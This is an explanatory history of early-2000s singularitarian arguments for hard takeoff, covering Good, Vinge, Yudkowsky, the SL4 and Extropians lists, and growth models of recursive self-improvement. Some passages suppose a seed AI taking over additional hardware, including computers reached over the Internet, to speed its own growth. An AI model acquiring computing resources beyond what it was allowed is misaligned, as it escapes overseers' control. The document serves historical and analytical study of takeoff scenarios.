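# Hard takeoff and near-term singularity expectations among early-2000s singularitarians

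## Who were the singularitarians, and what did they mean by a singularity?

The singularitarians were a small online community, active in the years around 2000, who expected people to build a machine more intelligent than any human and wanted to help. They argued on a few mailing lists, wrote long documents for the web, and from July 2000 had their own nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Many believed that an AI able to improve its own design would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks, days or even hours. Many also thought that a small team could build such an AI, and that it might exist within ten or twenty years. They called the event the singularity, a term that was older than the group and had more than one meaning.

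### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

The underlying argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

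The argument doesn't specify how fast machines would improve. Each generation could take ten years or an afternoon to design the next. It also leaves open whether the improvements would stay large or shrink from one generation to the next. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He thought the builders would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both.

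Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, named the idea and gave it a new date. In a talk to a computing conference, Vinge (2005) traced his own statements on the subject back to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, is his fullest early statement. It lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge relied mainly on that trend when he predicted success within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such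 claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He was less definite about what would come next. He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", but could answer only with analogies. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that could run such trials much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

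Vinge's paper was more cautious than its reputation suggests. He expected many false starts in developing the software, which would delay self-aware machines until hardware was well beyond the power of the brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If the minority were right, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity might never come. Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to the singularity than pure AI. The singularitarians mostly kept his dates but favored pure AI.

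### Three meanings of one word

By the end of the 1990s, people were using "singularity" to mean at least three things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the group's most prolific writer, tried to sort them out in a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, printed in March 2000. He objected to a columnist's definition of the singularity as the rapid pace of change and the resulting failure of prediction. In July 2001 he reposted the letter to the Extropians list, an older forum for enthusiasts of radical technology (Yudkowsky, 2001).

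According to the letter, the word "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence. In this sense, the singularity is an event that has happened once a mind smarter than any human exists, whether or not anything dramatic follows.

In the second meaning, the singularity is a limit on what humans can predict. Vinge said that a writer cannot describe a future containing beings more intelligent than the writer, and compared this to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down. Yudkowsky treated this limit as a consequence of the singularity in the first sense.

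The third meaning is runaway growth. The letter gives the arithmetic that made it attractive. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers then take over the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, so on paper infinitely many doublings happen in that time. Yudkowsky said that he and others had speculated along these lines "half-seriously". He complained that people then confused the idea with any graph that went to infinity, such as a curve of world population that does so in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence.

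Even his allies did not keep to this distinction. Gordon Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an introduction for newcomers, opened with the third meaning and defined the singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast. He relied on the same halving series, in which an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. He brought in the idea of a horizon only afterwards. Vinge had not been consistent either. In the 1993 paper he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but some pages later he identified the essence as the "intellectual runaway".

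The letter is also shaky as history. It credits Vinge with the first use of the word about the future, whereas Vinge himself quoted a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann speaking, in the 1950s, of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. (Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind.)

Yudkowsky (2007) later divided ideas about the singularity into three schools. In "accelerating change", which he associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, technology advances along smooth, predictable curves. The "event horizon" is Vinge's limit on prediction, and the "intelligence explosion" is the feedback loop that Good described. Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of the three support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of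 smarter-than-human AI conflicts with the event horizon, which makes that period unpredictable, and with the intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds would speed the trend up.

The group mostly settled on the first meaning. In the first issue of the Singularity Institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, sent out in May 2004, the institute's new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. His definition did not involve infinity.

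### The lists and the people

The Extropians list was the singularitarians' parent forum. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind, and many discussed the singularity without planning to do anything about it. Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate Singularitarian list there in April 1999, citing complaints that the older list had too little practical discussion, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had to approve each member, but he said he would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who was vaguely interested, because the movement had plenty of intelligent people and little money.

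Wanting to act still set Singularitarians apart. Worley defines a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", which excludes people who merely expect it. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) criticized Kurzweil on this ground, complaining that he cared about predicting the event but not about influencing it. Yudkowsky was replying to another member, who thought Kurzweil was trying to nudge events in a better direction by helping people understand them.

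The group discussed self-improving AI on the SL4 mailing list through most of the 2000s. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate how startling a person finds future technology. Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that advanced topics were preferred there to going over the basics again. Many of the same people kept posting to the Extropians list, and a good number of their dated predictions appeared there rather than on SL4.

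The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a tiny organization that aimed to build a self-improving AI that would be safe for humanity. In a bulletin, Emerson reported that its future development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and asked for donors to match a $10,000 appeal that would pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

Some names recur throughout the archives:

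- Eliezer Yudkowsky was the Institute's research fellow. He wrote most of the group's long documents, and any account of its views leans heavily on him.
- Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build a thinking machine, and was often Yudkowsky's opponent on SL4. He was the member who defended Kurzweil.
- Eugen Leitl, whose first name also appears as Eugene, tended to argue from physics. Leitl (2002) told the Extropians list that growth after a singularity would face clear kinetic limits, and added that it would still not take many years to dim the Sun.
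- Samantha Atkins was a software engineer who posted to both lists.
- Dan Clemmensen was a regular on the Extropians list in the 1990s and an early enthusiast.
- Dani Eder wrote an introduction to the singularity that Worley's FAQ recommended to beginners.
- Spike Jones, another Extropians regular, liked to ask for explicit models. Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, suggested that members try to derive equations for the different scenarios.
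- Robin Hanson, an economist, was the most systematic of the critics. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explained that conversations on the subject ranged too widely to examine anything properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians list.

### Seed AI and takeoff

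The group wanted to build a "seed AI". When Yudkowsky published a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in May 2000, the Foresight Institute (2000), which promotes nanotechnology, ran his notice describing a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own code. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a seed AI is "initially dumber than human", redesigns itself to become more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

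The other terms describe stages in such a system's development. Yudkowsky defined most of them in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from June 2001 on how to make a self-improving AI benevolent. An AI has human-equivalence in a given field when it understands human concepts and does work as good as a human's in that field. A human-equivalent AI has reached that threshold in general, a definition Yudkowsky admitted was ambiguous and arguable. An AI could surpass people at algebra long before it surpasses them at running a company, so there may be no single day on which it becomes their equal. Superintelligence lies far above the threshold. Yudkowsky, like Vinge, distinguished a weak form, which is human thought sped up enormously, from a strong form, which differs from human thought as human thought differs from a chimpanzee's.

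"Takeoff" is the passage from human-equivalent AI to superintelligence. The term was in use by September 1998, when Vinge divided the future into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff in *Singularity*, his reply to the commentators on the Extropians list. The *Creating Friendly AI* glossary puts the length of a hard takeoff at "days or hours" and allows it to begin while the AI is still below human level. In *singularity logic loop*, Jones, posting as spike66 (2002), described the hardest version he knew of, in which an AI writes all the remaining software by itself in the last few minutes, and asked the enthusiasts whether he had got it right. On the lists, a hard takeoff usually meant one that took minutes to weeks inside a single project, while a soft takeoff meant a slower climb, usually across a whole economy. Later usage is looser. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the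 discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, allows a hard takeoff to last months and a soft one to last years or decades.

How long takeoff lasts, which is what people mean by takeoff speed, is a separate question from when human-equivalent AI arrives. If human-equivalent AI arrives in year A and takeoff lasts S years, superintelligence arrives in year A + S. Evidence about A need not be evidence about S. Someone can consistently expect a three-day takeoff in the 2090s, or human-equivalent AI in 2010 followed by forty years of gradual improvement. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is a claim about A, and his "day or two" is a thought about S.

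The two were easy to conflate, probably because a takeoff of a few days would make them happen at nearly the same time. In January 2002 a correspondent on the Extropians list asked whether Yudkowsky was the person who had predicted "a hard take-off Singularity in 2006". Yudkowsky (2002) did not recall the prediction and gave a range of 2005 to 2020, without addressing the "hard take-off" part of the phrase.

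### The surviving record

Nearly all the evidence about the group comes from its archived emails, its web documents, and a few press reports. The best known report is "Making HAL Your Pal", an April 2001 *Wired* profile of Yudkowsky and his plans for a friendly AI. When a copy reached the Extropians list, a subscriber posting as Arctic Fox (2001) referred interested readers to the SL4 archive, where members were already discussing how the Institute should handle the media.

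The emails are dated, and their writers could not edit them later, but they are quick, informal and sometimes joking. The web documents are more careful, but their writers kept revising them. *The Plan to Singularity*, for example, dates from 1999 and proposed an open-source project with a whole AI industry around it. The surviving copy, last modified in April 2001, opens with a note that much of the text is obsolete and that a private research team would now build the seed AI. The body of the document therefore does not describe the Institute's strategy in 2001.

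The writers were few, vocal and self-selected, and they disagreed about a lot. Yudkowsky had written a set of "Singularitarian Principles", which Worley's FAQ described as just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be. Not everyone on the lists accepted a hard takeoff. Robert Bradbury, a fellow Extropian, imagined humanity adapting to the singularity over a thousand years or so and found the hard takeoff "rather questionable", at least in the physical realm. Leitl's remark about dimming the Sun was a reply to him.

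## Why would self-improvement go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks?

In the best-known argument for a fast takeoff, AIs design ever faster computers, and the takeoff lasts about four years. Singularitarians who expected days or weeks relied on further arguments, mostly about software. These are harder to make precise because they were not based on measured quantities.

### Faster computers designing faster computers

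In *Sites*, a November 1996 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He wanted the essay to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be, but it also contained the halving series that he later repeated in his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post, reproduced the passage, which starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years (Papworth, 2005). It changes this to two years of work, since engineers produce the doubling, and then to two subjective years of work, to allow for engineers who are AIs running on the computers they design.

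Most of the series' four years pass before computers become dramatically faster. After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed, so the first two doublings take three of the four years. The tenth, which makes computers about a thousand times as fast as they were at the start, comes only a day and a half before the end. All the remaining doublings happen in that last day and a half, when human-equivalent AI has already existed for nearly four years.

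The series also depends on two generous assumptions: that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the one before, and that the work speeds up in exact proportion to the computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that keeping up the historical trend has taken more and more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. Even *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of the 2008 restatement of the case for fast takeoff, rejects the idea that Intel's engineers would fall back to the 1998 pace of improvement if they had to use 1998 computers.

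The idea was older than the group. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out a more careful version. Ray Solomonoff, who studied the mathematics of inductive inference, used c for the size of the computer science community, counting humans and AIs together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending adds artificial researchers at the rate dc/dt = R·x, where R is the level of spending. A larger community improves computers faster, so the growth rate of x is A·c. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. Combining the two gives

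dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and c goes to infinity in finite time for any positive R. How soon it does so depends heavily on the budget. With R = 1, which means spending enough each year to duplicate the whole human community at the starting price, Solomonoff got 4.62 years. With a tenth of that he got 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid before that point, but he still thought a hundredfold increase likely within the eleven years. Those eleven years began only when the machines matched the whole computer science community, which he expected about ten years after the first machine of roughly human ability. His takeoff therefore lasts about two decades, even though it has the same runaway feedback as the halving series.

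Yudkowsky did not regard the series as a forecast either. In August 2001 Charles Hixson, a member of the Extropians list, reread the essay and used its argument about takeoff speed to calculate an arrival date. Assuming a first doubling of eighteen months, starting in March 2001, he found that the curve went vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky answered that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could begin only once human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing hardware.

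Yudkowsky's actual estimate, in the same reply, was that the curve would probably go vertical "after a couple of weeks, not a couple of years" once human-equivalent AI existed. He reasoned that the AI could improve its software and take over additional hardware. Neither has to wait for a new generation of chips, so the two-year doubling time no longer applies. But the message gives no figures for how much the software could improve, how much hardware the AI could add, or how long either step would take.

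Hixson reasonably replied that computers already played a part in nearly every phase of chip design, so the feedback had begun years earlier and was merely hard to notice. If he was right, some of the acceleration would come before human-equivalent AI, and the curve would bend less sharply at that point.

### Snaps and bottlenecks

Yudkowsky had made the software argument at more length three years earlier. In 1998 Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, said in Hanson's discussion of Vinge that he had no doubt human-level AI would come at some point, but that he doubted it would lead immediately to drastically greater intelligence. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and tried to answer it with three quantities.

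Power is the raw computing capacity available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of a given amount of power. Together they determine the AI's intelligence. A more intelligent AI can optimize its own code better, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. Better computers take months to appear, so power is fixed or has a ceiling in the short term, and at first the AI improves only by becoming more efficient.

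Whether the self-improvement loop continues depends on how much each gain in intelligence increases the AI's efficiency. If the increase is small, the gains shrink until the AI is stuck at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. Once each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI has reached the "Transcend Point" and keeps improving without help.

A simple sum shows why he expected the change between these to be abrupt. Suppose a first improvement adds one unit of intelligence, and each later round adds g times as much as the round before. If g is below 1, the total gain is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). That is 2 units for g = 0.5, 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99. If g is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in the AI's design that moves g from just under 1 to just over it can therefore turn a limited gain into an unlimited one.

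Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the Extropians list for evidence from comparable kinds of growth. Yudkowsky replied in September 1998 that a seed AI would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only when humans intervened or added computing power. He argued that each gain in intelligence either sustains further improvement or doesn't, so progress is either easy or very hard. He thought evolution had behaved the same way, with long periods of stability and then a leap such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw a similar pattern in AI research, which had produced a few big successes and a great many failures.

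One of the successes he listed was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. It is an awkward example because Solomonoff had reported in 1985 that EURISKO did well in several problem areas, but that Lenat had not managed to get it to devise good rules for improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this was because the program could not add new domains to its own abilities, and he guessed that a seed AI would meet its main bottleneck at a similar point. He thought an AI would have to understand its own architecture to write new abilities, and could otherwise only tune those it already had. He acknowledged that much of this was guesswork.

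The sum above doesn't specify how long each round takes, so it doesn't establish how fast a takeoff would be. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he allowed that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". A snap is a change that continues without outside help once it starts, and it could take an afternoon or a decade. The Cro-Magnon comparison doesn't settle the question, since that event was sudden only by the standards of evolution. *Why AI may not foom*, a later critique of the fast-takeoff case, raises the same objection to a comparison with nuclear chain reactions. The activity in Enrico Fermi's first reactor doubled every two minutes once the reaction sustained itself, but that rate comes from the physics of neutrons and gives no reason to expect a similar one for AI.

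### Why the AI would not stop at human level

Yudkowsky himself supplied a stronger form of More's objection. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps that level is a bottleneck for any mind, and an AI might stall there too. He admitted that this turned his own argument against him, because he had recently proposed "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

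He answered that human brains do not improve themselves in the relevant sense. Genes set up the process that wires the brain, and this process, which people do not control, is far less intelligent than the person it produces. The level of intelligence humans reached is therefore evidence about evolution and brain development, but only weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite its own design.

Yudkowsky still took the possibility of a stall seriously, and thought it depended on how much computing power the AI needed to reach human level. If the first seed AI were so crude that it needed a hundred times the power of a human brain to think at all, then learning to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does would free 99% of the machine, and its intelligence would rise sharply. But if human programmers wrote such efficient code that the AI reached human-equivalent ability on a tenth of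 a brain's power, it might have no spare capacity to grow into and no obvious waste to remove. In *Human AI to superhuman*, extracts he posted to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that such an AI could remain at human level for years, through two or three further doublings of computing power, with an upper limit of ten years.

His best guess was still a bottleneck somewhere below human level, then a snap that would carry the AI rapidly past that level. But his 1998 theory also allowed the AI to stay at human level for anywhere from a couple of weeks to ten years, depending on how much unused efficiency and hardware remained when it got there, which nobody could estimate.

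The other half of the reply was about what "human-equivalent" would mean for a machine. Yudkowsky thought an AI with every human mental ability would be well above human level, because it would also have the ordinary strengths of a computer. His example was Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, combined with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him in 1997. Such a player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, as part of the same thought, examine a million moves in a fraction of a second.

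Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper for a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, gave a fuller list of advantages:

- Speed in sequence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could carry out billions of steps, one after another, in the same time.
- Memory and attention. A program can work through a long task without getting bored, losing its place or running out of short-term memory.
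- Access to its own workings. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot inspect or edit their neurons. An AI could read its own code, and its designers might give it something like a sense of sight for code. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to painters with no visual cortex.
- Extra hardware. A project with an impressive result might attract enough money to buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power. By comparison, the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to the primate norm, in the five million years from Australopithecus to modern humans. Computing power that doubled every eighteen months would grow that much in 3.9 years.
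- Closer cooperation. AIs could pass thoughts and skills to each other directly, or merge into one larger mind. Six people have a fair advantage over one person, he wrote, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

The speed advantage is easy to exaggerate. A computer that performs a billion steps a second is five million times faster than a neuron, but a brain has about 10^14 synapses working in parallel, and the computer must use most of its speed to imitate them. Yudkowsky estimated that a human brain had millions to hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a 2002 personal computer. He therefore claimed the large speed-up mainly for simple, routine thinking, and said only that an AI's full intelligence might also run faster given enough hardware or optimization. He warned that the advantages of computer programs would not necessarily carry over to a real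 AI.

He concluded from the list that human-equivalent AI was not a stable condition. An AI might stay below human level for a long time, or well above it, but to stay at human level it would have to reach the limits of every kind of improvement at just the point where humans are, which he thought was too much of a coincidence. In his view, humans are only the first species clever enough to ask the question, and there is no reason for the first to be near a maximum.

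This is a fairly good argument that AI won't stop at human level, but a much weaker argument that it will improve quickly. An AI that improved steadily by a few percent a year would also pass human level without stopping.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Critics of fast takeoff could point out that humanity already improves itself and has not undergone an intelligence explosion. Culture makes it easier to acquire more culture, and economies have grown for centuries. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing between two kinds of process, both in a February 2002 post to SL4 during an exchange with Goertzel and in *Levels of Organization*.

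In a weakly self-improving process, the improvements come from something outside the process whose own abilities stay roughly the same. As Yudkowsky explained on SL4, human knowledge has grown more or less exponentially because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to find, but the brains that find it have hardly changed. Evolution produced the human line in a similar way. Useful genes accumulated and made further ones possible, while natural selection itself stayed the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements make the improver itself more capable. A seed AI that rewrites its own learning methods would be the first example.

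Goertzel had proposed three categories of self-improvement. In the first, as in humans, the basic learning machinery is fixed and only the higher-level methods change. In the second, a brain could add new neurotransmitters or alter how its neurons conduct signals. In the third, it could replace its neurons with something else. Yudkowsky matched the first category to weak self-improvement and the other two to strong self-improvement.

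Yudkowsky argued that because strong self-improvement is a different kind of process from the growth of human culture, culture's roughly exponential growth sets neither an upper bound on how fast self-improvement can go in its later stages nor a lower bound in its early ones. People usually remember the distinction as an argument for speed, but it also allows for a slow start. Human culture had a capable improver from the beginning, whereas a young seed AI would be very poor at improving itself. It might for a long time improve more slowly than exponentially, with the human programmers doing nearly all the work.

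*Levels of Organization* divides that long early period into stages. At first the AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it does. Later it can improve a handful of its components, but this does little to speed up the project. Later still it does a significant share of the work, although almost all of the progress comes from the programmers' creativity. In the last stage Yudkowsky listed, the AI makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but not as well.

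Yudkowsky left the next stage off the list because AI researchers treated the subject as taboo, but he discussed it anyway. He compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder and asked whether reaching one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. He also compared it to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first push matters less than how the dominoes are arranged. He wrote that "we have no idea" how soon the AI would reach the point of open-ended improvement, and "no idea how fast progress will occur after this point is reached".

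That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of a couple of weeks he had given Hixson the year before. He qualified the estimate in the email with "probably", and he wrote the paper for a more sceptical academic audience, which may explain part of the difference. His most careful account of the mechanism gives no estimate of takeoff speed.

### How much depends on the numbers

An equation makes it easier to see which parts of the argument bear on speed. Let c be the capability of the AI, with c = 1 at human level, and suppose that it grows according to

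dc/dt = k·c^p

where t is time in years. The exponent p describes how strongly present capability affects the rate of further improvement. The constant k sets the pace: an AI at human level improves at a rate of k human levels per year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* begins from the same equation in different letters.

If p is below 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential, because each doubling takes longer than the last. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. The table gives some values for k = 1.

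| p | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 999 years | never |
| 1/2 | 0.83 years | 61 years | never |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 3/2 | 0.59 years | 1.94 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.999 years | 1 year |

The first doubling takes between six months and a year in every row, while a thousandfold increase takes anywhere from one year to nearly a thousand years. It would be hard to tell from the first doubling alone which row the AI was on.

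The effect of k is just as large. With p = 2, the blow-up comes after a year if k = 1, a week if k = 52, and fifty years if k = 0.02, even though the recursion is the same in all three cases. A hard takeoff also doesn't require p to be above 1. At p = 1 and k = 52, capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows a thousandfold in about seven weeks. "The AI improves itself, and gets better at improving itself" is a claim about p, but how long the takeoff lasts also depends on k.

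In this scheme, the halving series has p = 2. If the AIs benefit from each small speed-up immediately instead of after each full doubling, k is about 0.35 and the blow-up comes after 2.9 years. For it to come after two weeks, k would have to be 26, about 75 times as large. An AI that had just reached human level would then be improving fast enough to double its capability in two weeks even without acceleration. That is a strong claim about a human-equivalent programmer, given that human programmers would have needed years to build the AI. The advantages in *Levels of Organization* are reasons to think the AI could work faster than they did, but Yudkowsky didn't estimate how much faster.

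It is also unclear what a thousandfold increase in capability would be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess as an example. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of winning have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are legitimate, and an exponent measured on one scale can be quite different on another. Early writers on takeoff rarely said which scale they meant.

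Members of SL4 eventually tried to write their assumptions down. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, posted six models to the list in February 2009 so that people could say which one they believed or offer a better one. In the simplest, a system improves in proportion to an engineer's effort (the p = 0 row of the table). In the second, the system improves itself in proportion to its capability (p = 1). In the third, its rate of improvement is inversely proportional to its capability (p = −1), so each increment takes longer than the one before and capability grows only as the square root of time.

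Hines then combined these models. If an engineer and her system work together, her contributions dominate at first and the system's eventually overtake them. His fifth model adds a threshold: self-improvement contributes nothing until the system reaches a certain capability, and after that it contributes in proportion to capability. Hines thought that most rhetoric about artificial general intelligence used this model. It is close to Yudkowsky's Transcend Point, where slow engineering abruptly gives way to rapid growth. But growth past the threshold is only exponential, and the model doesn't fix its rate, so the doubling time could be one day or ten years.

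The sixth model is the least favourable to a fast takeoff. The system has one part that it can modify and one that it can't, and every cycle has to pass through both. If n is the speed of the fixed part and m the speed of the modifiable part, the speed of the whole is 1/(1/n + 1/m), which never exceeds n however fast m becomes. If the fixed part starts out ten times as fast as the modifiable part (n = 10 and m = 1), and m grows at a rate equal to the speed of the whole, the system reaches half its maximum speed after 3.2 years, 90% after about 13 years and 99% after about 106. The singularitarians disagreed about questions such as whether a real AI would have a fixed part and how fast it would be. Physical experiments and chip production were obvious candidates.

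None of the six models goes to infinity in finite time. Hines did not fit any of them to data, and pointed out that they all treat capability as a single number, although a system could improve at chess without getting better at learning.

### The length of a cycle

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish a redesign before it can benefit from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explicitly includes the time each redesign cycle takes, which it calls the generation time. If cycles never get shorter than some fixed minimum, capability cannot reach infinity by any given date, however much each cycle adds, because only finitely many cycles fit before that date.

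The paper proves that singular growth, its term for growth to infinity in finite time, occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, and capability must increase without limit over the cycles. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows forever. Very large gains per cycle can't make up for times that shrink too slowly. If the times do shrink fast enough, even small, diminishing gains are sufficient, provided they add up without limit.

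The halving series meets both conditions. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher whose forecasts the singularitarians often cited, later found that the sum can be finite even if the speed of computers doesn't grow exponentially from one generation to the next. It is finite if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Real improvement cycles are unlikely to shrink to zero. According to the paper, the cycles that contribute to AI progress range from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process, to months, for a better way of pretraining a model, to seconds, for changes to the software scaffold around a model. The shortest cycles affect only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements quickly. The paper therefore considers a scenario in which growth accelerates while automation shortens the cycles, becomes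 a fast exponential once they can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

This rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but a hard takeoff only requires a finite improvement. Whether that can happen within two weeks depends on how long each cycle of self-improvement takes and how much capability it adds. If each cycle doubles the AI's capability, a thousandfold increase takes ten cycles. For those to fit into Yudkowsky's two weeks, the cycles must average about 34 hours or less. With cycles of three months, the same increase takes two and a half years.

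A cycle of about a day was more plausible for a seed AI, which could run each new version of its code on the hardware it already had, perhaps along with other computers it reached over the Internet. But the AI would still have to test each new version. If it could judge a change only by letting the new version work on hard problems for a month, each cycle would take at least a month, and ten doublings would take most of a year.

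## Where would the computing power and the physical tools come from?

Nobody can build a chip factory in two weeks, so an AI that took off that fast would have to grow on existing computers. To change the physical world, it would also need tools and services already for sale. By 2001 Yudkowsky thought both probably existed. In 1999 he had been much less sure about the computers and had planned to borrow them from the public.

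### Volunteers, supercomputers and clusters

In his 1998 answer to More, Yudkowsky also estimated the hardware that the efficient and crude versions of a seed AI would need. The efficient one might run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer in 2018. The crude one might need a tenth of the Internet of 2018, plus extra capacity because the program would be badly distributed, and still run "at glacial speeds".

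Yudkowsky's plan in 1999 was closer to the crude case. Projects such as distributed.net were already pooling the idle time of home computers to crack codes. That June, he told the Extropians list that he needed something similar, running over a faster Internet. He also needed open-source volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and a computing community that wanted to do it.

Yudkowsky feared that computers would not be powerful enough. Bill Gates was famous for promising Intel that Microsoft would write exciting software that would overwhelm any new chip, and Yudkowsky thought Gates was starting to break that promise. If ordinary programs stopped needing faster chips, Intel would have no money to develop faster ones. As his first practical step toward a seed AI, Yudkowsky therefore tried to keep up demand for home computers by designing a programming language for "scalable software",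 meaning programs that get better as well as faster on a more powerful computer. Chess programs already worked this way, and he wanted word processors and accounting programs to do the same.

The volunteers would also need a reason to take part. In May 1999 Yudkowsky suggested a "planetary EURISKO", in which participants would write their own rules of thumb. On the first of each month, their spare computing time would go to a single problem, such as the stock market or the layout of a chip. He did not think this arrangement could run Elisson, the seed AI he was designing. That August, Brian Atkins, who later helped found the Singularity Institute, raised the idea of a market in computer time. Yudkowsky warned that a market would make seed AIs too expensive to run unless people also had a tradition of running charity projects on a fixed day each month.

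By the time he published *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had given up on running the final program across the Internet and had thrown out large, polished parts of an earlier draft. His main reason was political. An AI running on the public's computers would need a lot of publicity, and he expected many people to react badly and perhaps demand laws against it. He also thought too many things could go wrong in a distributed run. He kept the idea only as a fallback, and recommended encouraging encryption in case the project ever needed it.

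Under the new plan, the researchers would develop the AI until it showed flashes of real creativity and began to reach the limits of its hardware. The computers in the Institute's basement might then be adequate, or the researchers might have to quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If no adequate computer existed, the takeoff would have to wait for the chip industry, and the researchers would continue their work and try again when a significantly better computer came out. Yudkowsky did not claim to know which of these would happen.

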